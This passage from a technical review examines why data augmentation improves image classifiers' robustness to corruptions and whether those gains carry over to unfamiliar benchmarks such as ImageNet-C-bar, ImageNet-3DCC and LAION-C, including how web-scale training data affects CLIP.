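| JPEG compression | 80.1 | 90.8 | 84.1 | 64.0 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 74.5 | 53.7 |

The low-pass filter reproduces the trade-off without any noise in training. Accuracy falls on contrast and fog and rises on blur, pixelation, JPEG compression and noise. This is good evidence that losing fine detail can cause the trade-off. But the filter raises accuracy on shot noise by only 7 points, compared with 25 for noise training, so a noise-trained network must learn something besides ignoring high frequencies.

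The opposite trade-off also appeared on ImageNet. A filter that removed only the lowest frequencies raised accuracy from 57% to 65% on fog and from 44% to 49% on contrast but lowered it from 45% to 40% on Gaussian noise.

### A failed prediction, and later work on frequency

Frequency is not the whole explanation, because training on noise with the same frequencies as fog can reduce accuracy on fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on such "fog noise", which they made by giving each wave a random strength that matched fog's typical strength at that frequency. The network became more robust to individual low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on fog fell at every severity level, from 96% to 91% at level 1 and from 74% to 46% at level 5.

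Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because much of the information in photographs is at low frequencies. Another possible reason is that the measure captures how strong each wave is but not how the waves line up, so fog noise and real fog can have the same average spectrum but look quite different.

*FSANet*, a September 2026 paper on dividing images into labelled regions, points to another gap in the measure. Squared difference from the clean image doesn't show whether a corruption removes high-frequency energy, as blur and JPEG compression do, or adds it, as noise does. In the paper's experiments, the network's encoder, which turns an image into features, filtered out most of the high-frequency energy from noise, but blur still affected the features. A network that has learned to discard unwanted detail may still struggle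 when useful detail is missing, which might help to explain why noise training lowered accuracy on motion blur in the table above.

How much a network relies on fine detail also depends on the dataset. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) removed high frequencies and tested networks on fog, Gaussian blur and elastic transformation. Removing high frequencies usually had little effect, but it mattered more for CIFAR-10 and TextileNet, a collection of fabric images. Explanations that fit CIFAR-10 may therefore fit other datasets less well.

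Training on blur and JPEG compression can also shift a network towards lower frequencies. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, an August 2026 paper, found this in networks that identify which AI generator made an image. Filtering the test images showed that a network trained on clean images relied on very fine texture, while one trained on corrupted images relied on coarser texture. Both networks still used patterns only a few tens of pixels across, so a shift to lower frequencies doesn't mean a network has started to recognise whole shapes.

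In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) measured how sensitive models are to each frequency and found that this varied with the dataset, training method and network design. They also changed this sensitivity by adding a term to the training objective, which improved accuracy on robustness tests. This is more direct evidence that frequency sensitivity affects robustness than a correlation between spectra and errors.

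*Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) extends the approach to vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. It calculates how much a corruption's spectrum overlaps with the frequencies the model gives weight to. The spectrum is the mean squared error of the greyscale image, split into frequency bands, so two corruptions with the same total error can overlap with those frequencies by different amounts.

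### Measuring transfer directly

Researchers can also measure which corruptions go together without first choosing an explanation. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, did this by training on one corruption and testing on another, in both directions. They define a model's robustness to a corruption $c$ as $R_c=A_c/A_{\text{clean}}$, its accuracy on corrupted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones. For corruptions 1 and 2, they train three identical networks: one on clean images only, and one with each corruption on half of its training images. The overlap score is

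$$O_{1,2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R_2^{(1)}-R_2^{(0)}}{R_2^{(2)}-R_2^{(0)}}+\frac{R_1^{(2)}-R_1^{(0)}}{R_1^{(1)}-R_1^{(0)}}\right)\right\},$$

where the superscript is the corruption used in training and 0 means none. Each fraction is the gain from training on the other corruption, as a share of the gain from training on the test corruption itself. A score of 1 means that the two are interchangeable in training, and 0 means no benefit overall.

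Suppose an ordinary network has a robustness of 0.5 to both corruptions, and training on either one raises robustness to that corruption to 0.9. If training on corruption 1 also raises robustness to corruption 2 to 0.9, but training on corruption 2 doesn't change robustness to corruption 1, the score is ½(1 + 0) = 0.5. The score would also be 0.5 if training on each corruption raised robustness to the other to 0.7. The formula also replaces negative results with 0, so it can't show how much training on one corruption reduces robustness to the other.

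Laugros and colleagues calculated the scores for ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, using a 100-category subset of ImageNet and two network designs. Noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression overlapped significantly, as the frequency explanation predicts. The two designs gave very similar results.

They also looked for corruptions that the benchmark misses and found two that had no overlap with any of its 15. One paints over the edges of an image, and the other covers a random square. Rusak and colleagues' network trained on clumped adversarial noise beat an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C but did worse on both of these. Its corruption error was 58% on painted edges, compared with 53% for the ordinary network, and 71% on the covered square, compared with 63%. AugMix did slightly better than the ordinary network on painted edges and no better on the square.

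A second paper by the same team, *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021), sorted 40 corruptions into six groups with similar patterns of overlap. Laugros and colleagues then tested 21 other models. The average correlation between the models' robustness to one corruption and their robustness to another was 0.67 within a group and 0.10 between groups. A model's robustness to one kind of blur therefore helps predict its robustness to other blurs, but barely helps predict its robustness to colour distortion. Blurs and "fine-grain artifacts" formed separate groups, although both affect fine detail, so frequency alone doesn't determine the grouping.

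Cross-training changes only the training corruption, so it shows that training on one corruption causes better results on another, but it doesn't show why. The correlations among the 21 models are weaker evidence of cause, since those models differ in design, size and training data.

For each of 13 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, Yin and colleagues trained a model on all the others they could generate, at the same severity level, and tested it on the one left out. The error rate on shot noise fell from 32.3% to 6.6%, and on contrast from 17.8% to 9.9%. On fog, it fell only from 10.0% to 9.4%, although training included changes in brightness and contrast. On brightness, it rose slightly.

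In *AR2*, Zhang, Wang and Zhao (2025) repaired a trained network for each of 15 corruptions separately, at severity level 3, and measured its error on the other 14. Their method alternates fine-tuning with a step that makes the network respond to the same parts of an image with and without the corruption. On CIFAR-10-C, error rose in only seven of the 210 combinations, six from repairing contrast and one from repairing fog. On ImageNet-C, corruption error rose in 72 of the 210, by an average of 0.84 percentage points.

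These results imply that repairing a network for noise did not raise its errors on fog or contrast on CIFAR-10-C, so the trade-off in Yin and colleagues' table is avoidable. It is less clear how much of this is due to the extra step. Without it, fine-tuning reduced the corruption error on Gaussian noise only from 186% to 166%, a much smaller gain than other researchers have achieved with simple noise training, so the baseline may have been poorly tuned.

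### Where the explanations conflict

Noise training helps with some kinds of blur but not others. In Yin and colleagues' results, it raised accuracy on glass blur by 24 points but lowered it on motion and defocus blur. These results favour an explanation based on similarity between corruptions over one based on frequency, because noise training should help with every kind of blur if all that mattered were reduced reliance on fine detail. The shuffled pixels in glass blur produce a noise-like grain, and Mintun and colleagues found that Patch Gaussian, which adds Gaussian noise to part of an image, is close to glass blur in their feature space.

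Frequency explains the results on pixelation and JPEG compression better than minimal sample distance does. Training on noise improved accuracy on both corruptions, as the frequency explanation predicts, while minimal sample distance was only weakly related to errors on them. However, none of the nine operations in the test of 512 schemes added noise, so few of the schemes may have come close to either corruption.

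The explanations also differ on whether training can do harm. Adding operations to a scheme can bring its nearest sample closer to a corruption but, apart from chance in sampling, can't move it farther away. Minimal sample distance therefore can't explain why noise training lowers accuracy on contrast by 25 points, but the frequency explanation can. In the fog noise experiment, the frequency explanation predicts a benefit, but the network got worse. Similarity could explain this if fog noise and fog change a network's features differently, but Yin and colleagues did not test that.

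### Flat minima

In *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, Yoo and Yoon (2025) attribute robustness to a general property of the trained network instead of a match with particular corruptions. They argue that good augmentations lead to a flat minimum, a setting of the weights where small changes hardly increase the loss, because a change to the image can have the same effect as a change to the weights. For example, if a network multiplies a pixel value $x$ by a weight $w$, raising either by 10% gives the same output. A network that performs well on all images close to a training image should therefore tolerate small changes to its weights. Yoo and Yoon derive a limit on the error under new conditions that gets tighter as this tolerance grows.

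The theory assumes that the augmentations fill the space immediately around each image. Yoo and Yoon tested this assumption on five augmentation methods. RandAugment applies randomly chosen operations, PixMix blends in other pictures, and DeepAugment and StyleAug use a second network to change an image's style. For each method, the table shows the share of augmented images within a short distance of the original (0.1 for CIFAR-100 and 40 for ImageNet) and the error score on the corrupted test set, where lower is better.

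| Training | Close to original, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100-C score | Close to original, ImageNet | ImageNet-C score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra augmentation | – | 59.1 | – | 69.4 |
| AugMix | 2.02% | 42.6 | 1.13% | 69.3 |
| RandAugment | 0.61% | 46.6 | 0.34% | 66.9 |
| PixMix | 0.12% | 35.1 | 0.54% | 61.5 |
| DeepAugment | 0% | 62.3 | 1.10% | 56.7 |
| StyleAug | 0% | 70.9 | 0.01% | 75.5 |

Methods that produced almost no images close to the original did worse than no extra augmentation, as the theory predicts. DeepAugment also fits the theory, since it produced nearby images only on ImageNet and helped only there. But Yoo and Yoon also claim that a higher share of nearby images brings a larger gain, and their results contradict this. PixMix had far fewer than AugMix on CIFAR-100 and a much better score, while AugMix had the highest share on ImageNet and hardly improved the score. There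 are only five methods, and they differ in many other ways, so even the broader pattern could have another cause.

Kireev and colleagues provide a counterexample. When they added noise to every CIFAR-10 training image, average accuracy on corrupted images rose, even though almost none of the training images stayed close to their originals. Flatness is also a property of the whole network, so it can't by itself explain why training with noise helps with some corruptions and hurts with others.

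## Do gains from data augmentation hold on unfamiliar corruptions?

Most augmentation methods still help on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C, but usually less than they do on ImageNet-C itself. The best evidence comes from ImageNet-C-bar (written with a bar over the C), a second test set that Mintun and colleagues built to be as different from ImageNet-C as possible.

They used it to test several augmentation methods, including AugMix, which blends altered copies of an image, and Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to a random square of the image. DeepAugment passes the image through a second network that normally reproduces its input, and changes that network's internal values so that it outputs a distorted image. ImageNet-C also includes the noise that Patch Gaussian adds, so Patch Gaussian's score on that benchmark partly reflects a corruption seen in training.

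### How the new test set was built

Mintun and colleagues chose the corruptions as follows:

1. They adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise patterns available online. These included warps, blurs, colour distortions, added noise and shapes that hide parts of the picture. Each had ten strengths, all mild enough for a person to recognise the content.
2. They assembled 100,000 candidate test sets, each with ten corruptions at five strengths. They accepted a set only if an ordinary ResNet-50 had nearly the same average error on it as on ImageNet-C, to within 1%.
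3. For every corruption in a set, they measured the distance to the nearest ImageNet-C corruption, in the feature space they also used for minimal sample distance.
4. They ranked the 30 corruptions by how much each one added to a set's distance from ImageNet-C, repeated the procedure five times, and kept the top ten.
5. Several accepted sets contained those ten at different strengths, so they picked the one whose average error was closest to ImageNet-C's.

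The ResNet-50 trained with only routine augmentation had an error of 58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on the new set. If the two sets had not been matched in difficulty, an augmented model's higher error on the new set could mean either that its training failed to carry over or that the new images were harder for every model. Matching was also necessary because stronger corruptions tend to move an image's features farther, so the search for the most distant corruptions would otherwise probably have picked the hardest ones at their highest strengths.

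The team decided how to select corruptions before looking at any augmentation method's scores, so they did not pick corruptions to make particular methods look bad.

### How much of the gain remains

The share of a method's gain that survives on the new set is

$$\text{gain kept}=\frac{E^{\text{new}}_{\text{ordinary}}-E^{\text{new}}_{\text{augmented}}}{E^{\text{old}}_{\text{ordinary}}-E^{\text{old}}_{\text{augmented}}},$$

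where $E$ is the average error, "old" is ImageNet-C and "new" is ImageNet-C-bar. The next table applies this formula to the published errors, which are in per cent. It includes AutoAugment, whose operations came from an automated search for accuracy on clean images, and Stylized-ImageNet, which repaints photographs in the style of other pictures.

| Training | Error, old set | Error, new set | Gain, old set | Gain, new set | Gain kept |
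|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| Adversarial noise, 3-by-3 clumps | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |

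AugMix and Patch Gaussian are practically tied on ImageNet-C, but AugMix is 4.2 points better on the new set. A developer who compared them only on ImageNet-C would have had no reason to prefer either.

Methods that combine many kinds of change kept more of their gain than methods that add only noise. Mintun and colleagues suggest a broad mixture is more likely to contain something similar to a new corruption. Stylized-ImageNet doesn't fit this pattern well, since it changes images in a wide variety of ways but kept only a third of its gain. They suggest it mainly changes texture and so helps most with fine-grained corruptions, which are less common in the new set.

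Some of these percentages are rough. AutoAugment's gains are only 2 or 3 points, and scores varied by a few tenths of a point between training runs. For adversarial noise and the two DeepAugment rows, the team used ready-made models trained with different settings, so the ordinary ResNet-50 is not an exact baseline for them.

Mintun and colleagues built a similar set of ten corruptions for CIFAR-10, some of which differ from those used for ImageNet. On this set, AutoAugment kept 80% of its gain, AugMix 70% and Patch Gaussian 33%. The methods rank in the same order as on ImageNet, but each kept more of its gain.

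### Is the new set simply harder?

Matching the error of one ordinary network doesn't guarantee that the two sets are equally hard for other networks. Mintun and colleagues therefore tested five models that do not rely mainly on augmentation for their robustness. Here are their errors, in per cent:

| Model | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101, trained on web images | 38.1 | 39.2 |
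| EfficientNet-B0 | 55.7 | 53.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 with Noisy Student | 52.1 | 52.2 |
| ViT-S, a small vision transformer | 44.5 | 41.1 |
| ResNeSt-50 | 44.4 | 41.6 |

Three models did better on the new set, one scored about the same and one did slightly worse, but all seven augmented ResNet-50s did worse. This is good evidence that the new set isn't harder in general and that the augmented models lost part of their advantage because the corruptions were unfamiliar.

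However, one model in the control group, Noisy Student, also uses augmentation, combined with a procedure in which one network labels images for another. Compared with the plain EfficientNet-B0, it lowered error by 3.6 points on ImageNet-C but only 1.2 points on the new set. It kept about a third of its gain, which is closer to the augmented models' results than it appears from the raw scores.

### The choice of ten corruptions

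An average over ten corruptions can depend heavily on one or two of them. These are the errors on each, in per cent:

| Corruption | Ordinary | AutoAugment | Patch Gaussian | AugMix | DeepAugment with AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue noise | 68.6 | 54.8 | 60.3 | 43.2 | 34.9 |
| Single-frequency waves | 79.0 | 78.8 | 76.7 | 67.4 | 48.0 |
| Concentric sine waves | 84.7 | 86.5 | 82.1 | 76.3 | 69.7 |
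| Plasma noise | 71.7 | 68.3 | 74.1 | 72.2 | 67.9 |
| Checkerboard | 49.4 | 43.8 | 48.5 | 46.1 | 49.8 |
| Brown noise | 37.5 | 34.5 | 38.9 | 38.8 | 35.2 |
| Perlin noise | 34.3 | 33.8 | 34.6 | 32.4 | 30.6 |
| Caustic refraction | 42.8 | 43.8 | 42.1 | 39.2 | 39.8 |
| Sparkles | 32.4 | 36.1 | 32.1 | 32.3 | 32.9 |
| Inverse sparkles | 76.7 | 77.1 | 76.5 | 76.4 | 74.3 |

All four augmented models improved on blue noise, which scatters dark pixels over the image. None improved much on either kind of sparkles, and AutoAugment did worse on both. DeepAugment with AugMix cut the error on single-frequency waves by 31 points but barely changed the error on the checkerboard, which hides squares of the image.

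Mintun and colleagues point out that without two of the ten corruptions, blue noise and the checkerboard, AutoAugment would have an error of 57.3% and Patch Gaussian 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training. Those two methods would then appear to have little or no benefit, while AugMix would still be ahead at 54.3%.

That example removes corruptions on which AutoAugment did especially well. If sparkles and concentric sine waves were removed instead, where it did worst relative to ordinary training, its gain would be 3.1 points, the same as on ImageNet-C. AutoAugment therefore keeps either all of its gain or almost none, depending on which two corruptions are missing. Patch Gaussian's result varies less. Even without plasma and brown noise, its two worst corruptions, it would gain only 1.9 points.

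Blue noise could also be left out on principle, since Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that it is conceptually similar to impulse noise, which ImageNet-C already contains, and that its large distance may be a failure of their measure. Without it, the gains on the other nine corruptions fall to 0.3 points for Patch Gaussian, 3.0 for AugMix and 6.7 for DeepAugment with AugMix. AugMix would then keep about a third of its ImageNet-C gain instead of 60%.

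More recent models show similarly large differences between corruptions. *Later Is Better* (2026) tests two small vision transformers that drop or merge parts of the image to save computation. At severity level 5, the models using the standard version of this technique were 66% and 60% accurate on brown noise but 31% and 25% accurate on concentric sine waves.

### Are sparkles and checkerboards too artificial?

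Ordinary cameras don't cover photographs with a checkerboard. If these corruptions never occur in use, a developer could reasonably ignore poor results on them.

The benchmark from Mintun and colleagues is meant to test corruptions nobody has prepared for. They describe an ideal robust model as one that copes with any valid corruption, including those missing from every earlier benchmark. People can still recognise the objects behind the benchmark's sparkles, so a model that fails on these images is not robust in this general sense. This is a good argument against treating an ImageNet-C score as evidence of general robustness. The benchmark is less useful for predicting how a model will perform on images from a particular camera, because it gives ten unusual patterns equal weight, which doesn't reflect how often real faults occur.

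The objection also doesn't apply to every new corruption. The CIFAR-10 version includes transverse chromatic aberration, a lens fault that misaligns colours and leaves fringes along edges. Patch Gaussian raised the error on it from 42.9% to 59.5%, while AugMix lowered it to 19.2%. A method that does well on the usual benchmark can therefore make a model much worse at handling a fault found in real lenses.

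### Corruptions that follow the shape of the scene

ImageNet-3DCC offers more realistic unfamiliar corruptions. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, note that ImageNet-C's operators ignore scene depth and treat the whole image alike. In a real photograph, an out-of-focus lens blurs some distances more than others, and fog hides distant objects first. Their method uses a second network to estimate depth from each photograph and adjusts the corruption to match. Some of the set's 12 corruptions, such as low light and video compression errors, don't depend on depth.

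To check whether their focus effects were realistic, Kar and colleagues created them on 200 images with their own method and with Adobe After Effects, a commercial program. They then ran both versions through a network that estimates which way each surface faces. The network's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.80, higher than the correlation between its errors on the After Effects images and on ImageNet-C's defocus blur. This supports the realism of the focus effects but doesn't test the other corruptions.

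ImageNet-3DCC isn't as unfamiliar as ImageNet-C-bar because, like ImageNet-C, it contains fog, motion blur and noise. Kar and colleagues found that models generally followed similar trends on ImageNet-3DCC and ImageNet-C, with some exceptions. Rusak and colleagues' adversarial noise training beat AugMix on ImageNet-C but only matched it on ImageNet-3DCC. Adding DeepAugment to AugMix also helped much more on ImageNet-C than on ImageNet-3DCC.

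They also measured the effect of training on ImageNet-C's corruptions, again with a network that estimates surface directions. The training reduced the network's average error (multiplied by 100) from 6.43 to 5.78 on those corruptions, but only from 6.13 to 5.94 on the 3D ones, a gain 29% as large.

Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio (2024), in *Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap*, report results for all three sets. Their own method, AFA, adds a wave pattern of random frequency and direction to each colour channel of the training images. They compare it with TrivialAugment, which applies one randomly chosen operation at a random strength, and PRIME, which draws image changes from very broad distributions. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each method added to a ResNet-50:

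| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | ImageNet-3DCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 4.2 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| TrivialAugment | 4.2 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| PRIME | 10.0 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| AFA | 7.0 | 7.7 | 5.0 |
| PRIME with AFA | 14.7 | 14.3 | 9.0 |

On ImageNet-C-bar, AFA appears to keep more than 100% of its gain, but that set includes single-frequency waves and concentric sine waves, which look much like AFA's training images. ImageNet-3DCC is a fairer test, and AFA kept 71% of its gain there. In general, a corruption unlike those in ImageNet-C may still resemble a method's training images.

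AugMix also gained more on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C here, whereas in the earlier study it kept only 60% of its gain. Its gain on ImageNet-C-bar was similar in both studies, at 4.7 points here and 5.3 in the earlier one. The percentages differ mainly because AugMix gained 4.2 points on ImageNet-C here, compared with 8.9 in the earlier study. Training settings differed between the studies, and the file format may also have mattered, since Mintun and colleagues corrupted their images in memory. A high percentage can mean that a method gained little on ImageNet-C, so the gains need to be reported alongside it.

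ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar aren't equally difficult for every model design either. Vaish and colleagues also tested a compact transformer whose basic training already blended pairs of images. Before they added any of the methods in the table, it was 43.9% accurate on ImageNet-C and 50.3% on ImageNet-C-bar. For such a model, the two raw scores are weak evidence of transfer, and each method needs to be compared with the same model trained without it.

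### Has the gap narrowed?

More recent methods do better on unfamiliar corruptions than AugMix, but they don't consistently keep a larger share of their gains. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) add images from a generative model to the training set, repaint some images in the style of paintings, and apply TrivialAugment. The next table gives the accuracy gains on the old and new corruptions in percentage points, with the share kept in brackets.

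| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 15.0, 12.0 (80%) | 14.9, 11.7 (78%) | 11.5, 3.0 (26%) |
| TrivialAugment | 15.6, 13.8 (89%) | 16.9, 12.0 (71%) | 15.0, 6.4 (43%) |
| Siedel and colleagues' method | 19.8, 15.6 (79%) | 23.0, 15.0 (65%) | 24.6, 13.7 (56%) |
| Mixup with CutMix | 3.1, 9.8 (over 100%) | 4.9, 11.4 (over 100%) | 5.7, 7.1 (over 100%) |

The 2025 method has the largest gain on the new corruptions in all three datasets. It keeps a larger share of its gain than AugMix does on TinyImageNet, a smaller share on CIFAR-100 and about the same share on CIFAR-10. The figures come from the best of three training runs, so small differences may not mean much. The method also helped a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on TinyImageNet. Its accuracy rose by 7.4 points on the old corruptions and 3.4 points on the new ones,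 which is 46% as much.

The gains from adding noise to training images carry over poorly to new corruptions. On CIFAR-10, Siedel and colleagues compared Random Erasing, which covers a random part of each image, with and without added noise. The noise raised accuracy by 12.2 points on the old corruptions but only 3.0 points on the new ones, although they left out every noise type in the test sets.

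By contrast, Mixup and CutMix together help little on the old corruptions but a good deal on the new ones. Mixup blends two whole images and their labels, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another. Random Erasing alone behaves similarly on CIFAR-10, with gains of 1.3 points on the old corruptions and 7.9 on the new ones. These methods may help more on the new corruptions because covering or replacing part of an image resembles the checkerboard corruption, but Siedel and colleagues don't report results for each corruption, so this is only a guess.

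*Suppress and Diversify* reports 2026 scores for a ResNet-50 on full-size ImageNet. The scores are mean corruption errors (mCE), so the gains below are in mCE points.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | ImageNet-3DCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 3.9 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| TrivialAugment | 6.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| Mixup | 5.0 | 8.0 | 3.1 |
| Modern training recipe | 10.2 | 13.3 | 10.9 |

The modern recipe, which combines stronger augmentation with better optimisation, shows no loss on the unfamiliar sets. It also raises accuracy on clean images from 75.7% to 80.7%, so part of its benefit comes from better classification overall. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of augmentation and optimisation.

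The paper's own method, which isn't a form of data augmentation, still helped more on ImageNet-C than on other corruptions. It uses altered images during training to find the parts of a network that respond most steadily, and replaces the other parts with varied copies of them. On an ordinary ResNet-50, it lowered the mCE by 4.3 points on ImageNet-C, 1.2 on ImageNet-C-bar and 1.9 on ImageNet-3DCC. Adding it to AugMix lowered the mCE by 4.7 points on ImageNet-C but raised it by 0.6 on ImageNet-C-bar.

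The gap has therefore closed for at least one broad training recipe, but not for every newer technique. Some papers on new augmentation methods still report corruption results on the old set. *MoireDB* (2025), for example, blends training images with patterns of interference fringes and measures robustness on the 15 corruption types in CIFAR-C. Such a score can't distinguish a method like Patch Gaussian from one like AugMix.

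## Are models trained on web images robust, or have they seen the corruptions before?

Both are probably true to some extent. Large models trained on web images do well on ImageNet-C, and some also do well on corruptions designed to be rare online. But the web is full of blurred, noisy and compressed pictures, so a high ImageNet-C score no longer shows that a model can handle corruptions missing from its training.

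Researchers can inspect the 1.3 million photographs that an ImageNet classifier trains on, and they choose its augmentations. OpenAI's CLIP instead learned to match images with captions using 400 million pairs from the web. It can classify a new image without further training by picking the category name that fits best. Open-source versions train on LAION, a family of public datasets scraped from the web. One of them, LAION-400M, is about as large as OpenAI's dataset.

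In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found pictures resembling all four groups of corruptions. They did not estimate how common such pictures are, but even 0.1% of 400 million would be 400,000 images. Mintun and colleagues' experiment with impulse noise suggests that a small share of relevant examples can be enough to improve robustness. ImageNet's photographs also came from the web and surely include some blurry ones, so ImageNet-C's corruptions were not all completely new even to older models.

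### Test images and kinds of corruption

Web training data could include ImageNet-C's source photographs, or other photographs with the same kinds of corruption. Removing duplicates of the test images from the training data addresses only the first possibility.

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) counted near-duplicates, which are copies that differ only by a small shift or crop. It found that LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of 0.14% of the ImageNet validation images used to make ImageNet-C, or about 70 of 50,000. Even if CLIP got all 70 right only because of these copies, they would raise its accuracy by at most 0.14 percentage points. ImageNet's own training set contains near-duplicates of 2.67% of the validation images, so this problem is larger for ImageNet classifiers than for CLIP.

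Exposure to the test photographs therefore can't explain high scores on ImageNet-C. Models might score well because they saw the same kinds of corruption in training, but this is much harder to measure. The best evidence comes from similar experiments on artistic styles.

### Retraining without similar images

CLIP is far better than ImageNet classifiers at recognising sketches and paintings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested whether this was because its training data contained pictures very similar to the test images. They measured similarity with a separate CLIP model, which turns each image into a vector. The similarity $s(x,t)$ of images $x$ and $t$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and equals 1 if the vectors point in the same direction.

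1. They started with LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without near-identical pictures, and added ImageNet's training images.
2. For each test image $t$, they found its similarity to the closest ImageNet training image, $\max_{z\in\text{ImageNet}}s(z,t)$.
3. They removed every web image $x$ that was closer to $t$ than that.
4. They trained a new CLIP model from scratch on the remaining images.

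The new training set was then no closer to the test images than ImageNet is. The table shows accuracy in per cent. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other artistic versions of objects.

| Web images removed | Number removed | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
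| Those close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| Those close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| Those close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

Removing the training images closest to ImageNet-Sketch lowered CLIP's accuracy on it by only 5.4 points. An ImageNet classifier as accurate as CLIP on photographs would be expected to score about 14% on the sketches, so most of CLIP's 36-point advantage remained. The team concluded that close matches help but are not the main reason for CLIP's performance.

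However, their method removed only images similar to individual test images, not all images in the same style. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, the method would remove similar dog sketches but keep sketches of other animals. CLIP could still learn what sketches look like from the ones that remained.

### Retraining without a whole style

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, closed this gap by removing the style itself. One team member labelled 19,000 LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Renditions are pictures with flat or simplified textures, such as sketches, paintings and clip art. The team trained classifiers on 13,000 of these labels and used them to sort all of LAION-200M. They accepted an image as natural or as a rendition only above a confidence threshold at which 98% of such decisions were correct on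 a validation set.

At least 7.9% of the images in LAION-200M are renditions, such as sketches and paintings. After the 2023 study removed close matches to all six test sets, at least 6.4% of the remaining images, or about 12 million, were renditions, so the model trained on them had still seen many sketches and paintings.

The team then trained CLIP from scratch on 57 million natural images and compared it with models trained on other sets of the same size. They also removed misplaced images from the test sets, since some "rendition" sets contained photographs and vice versa. Here are the average accuracies on the cleaned sets, in per cent:

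| Training images (57 million in total) | Natural test images | Rendition test images |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 41 million natural, 16 million renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0 | 39.6 |

The model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on the random sample. The gap was not due to the natural set being too narrow or too small, because replacing 13 million natural images with renditions recovered all the lost accuracy, as the second row shows. On most rendition test sets, the model trained on natural images had about 40% of the other model's accuracy at every training size the team tried, from 4 million to 57 million images.

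The two studies are compatible. CLIP needs sketches in its training data, but they don't have to be near copies of the test sketches. A fairly small number may be enough, since the random sample matched the mixed sets with an estimated 8 to 14% renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that the more natural images a model trained on, the fewer renditions it needed to reach a given accuracy on them.

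### From styles to corruptions

If CLIP handles sketches mainly because it trained on sketches, it may handle blur mainly because it trained on blurred photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their findings to hold for other kinds of images, but neither study tested ImageNet-C or tried to remove corrupted images. Under the 2024 labelling rules, blurry, grainy or low-resolution photographs counted as natural if their texture survived, while those that had lost most of it were labelled ambiguous or renditions. The "natural" training set therefore contained many mildly corrupted pictures.

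Corruptions also differ from styles in ways that could change the result. A sketch replaces an object's colours and textures with lines, whereas a slightly blurred photograph keeps most of what a model uses to recognise the object. A model trained only on sharp photographs might therefore handle mild blur much better than sketches. Severe blur is more like a sketch because it also removes texture.

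Corrupted images are also harder to filter out than paintings. People can usually agree on whether a picture is a painting, but blur and noise vary continuously, and every camera adds a little of both. A researcher who wanted to remove all blurred pictures would have to choose a cut-off, and the result could depend on that choice.

### Corruptions chosen to be rare online

Instead of filtering the training data, Li and colleagues changed the test. Their benchmark, LAION-C, has six corruptions that they intended to be rare even in web-scale datasets:

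| Corruption | What it does | Setting, level 1 to level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a small picture of similar colour | Tile size, 4 to 28 |
| Glitched | Shifts blocks sideways and misaligns the colours | 4 to 20 blocks |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as columns of short, bent lines | 224 to 60 columns |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with squares, circles and stars | 150 to 1,000 shapes |
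| Stickers | Pastes in small patches of other photographs | 100 to 1,200 patches |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of squares in a checkerboard pattern | 50 to as much as 255 brightness steps |

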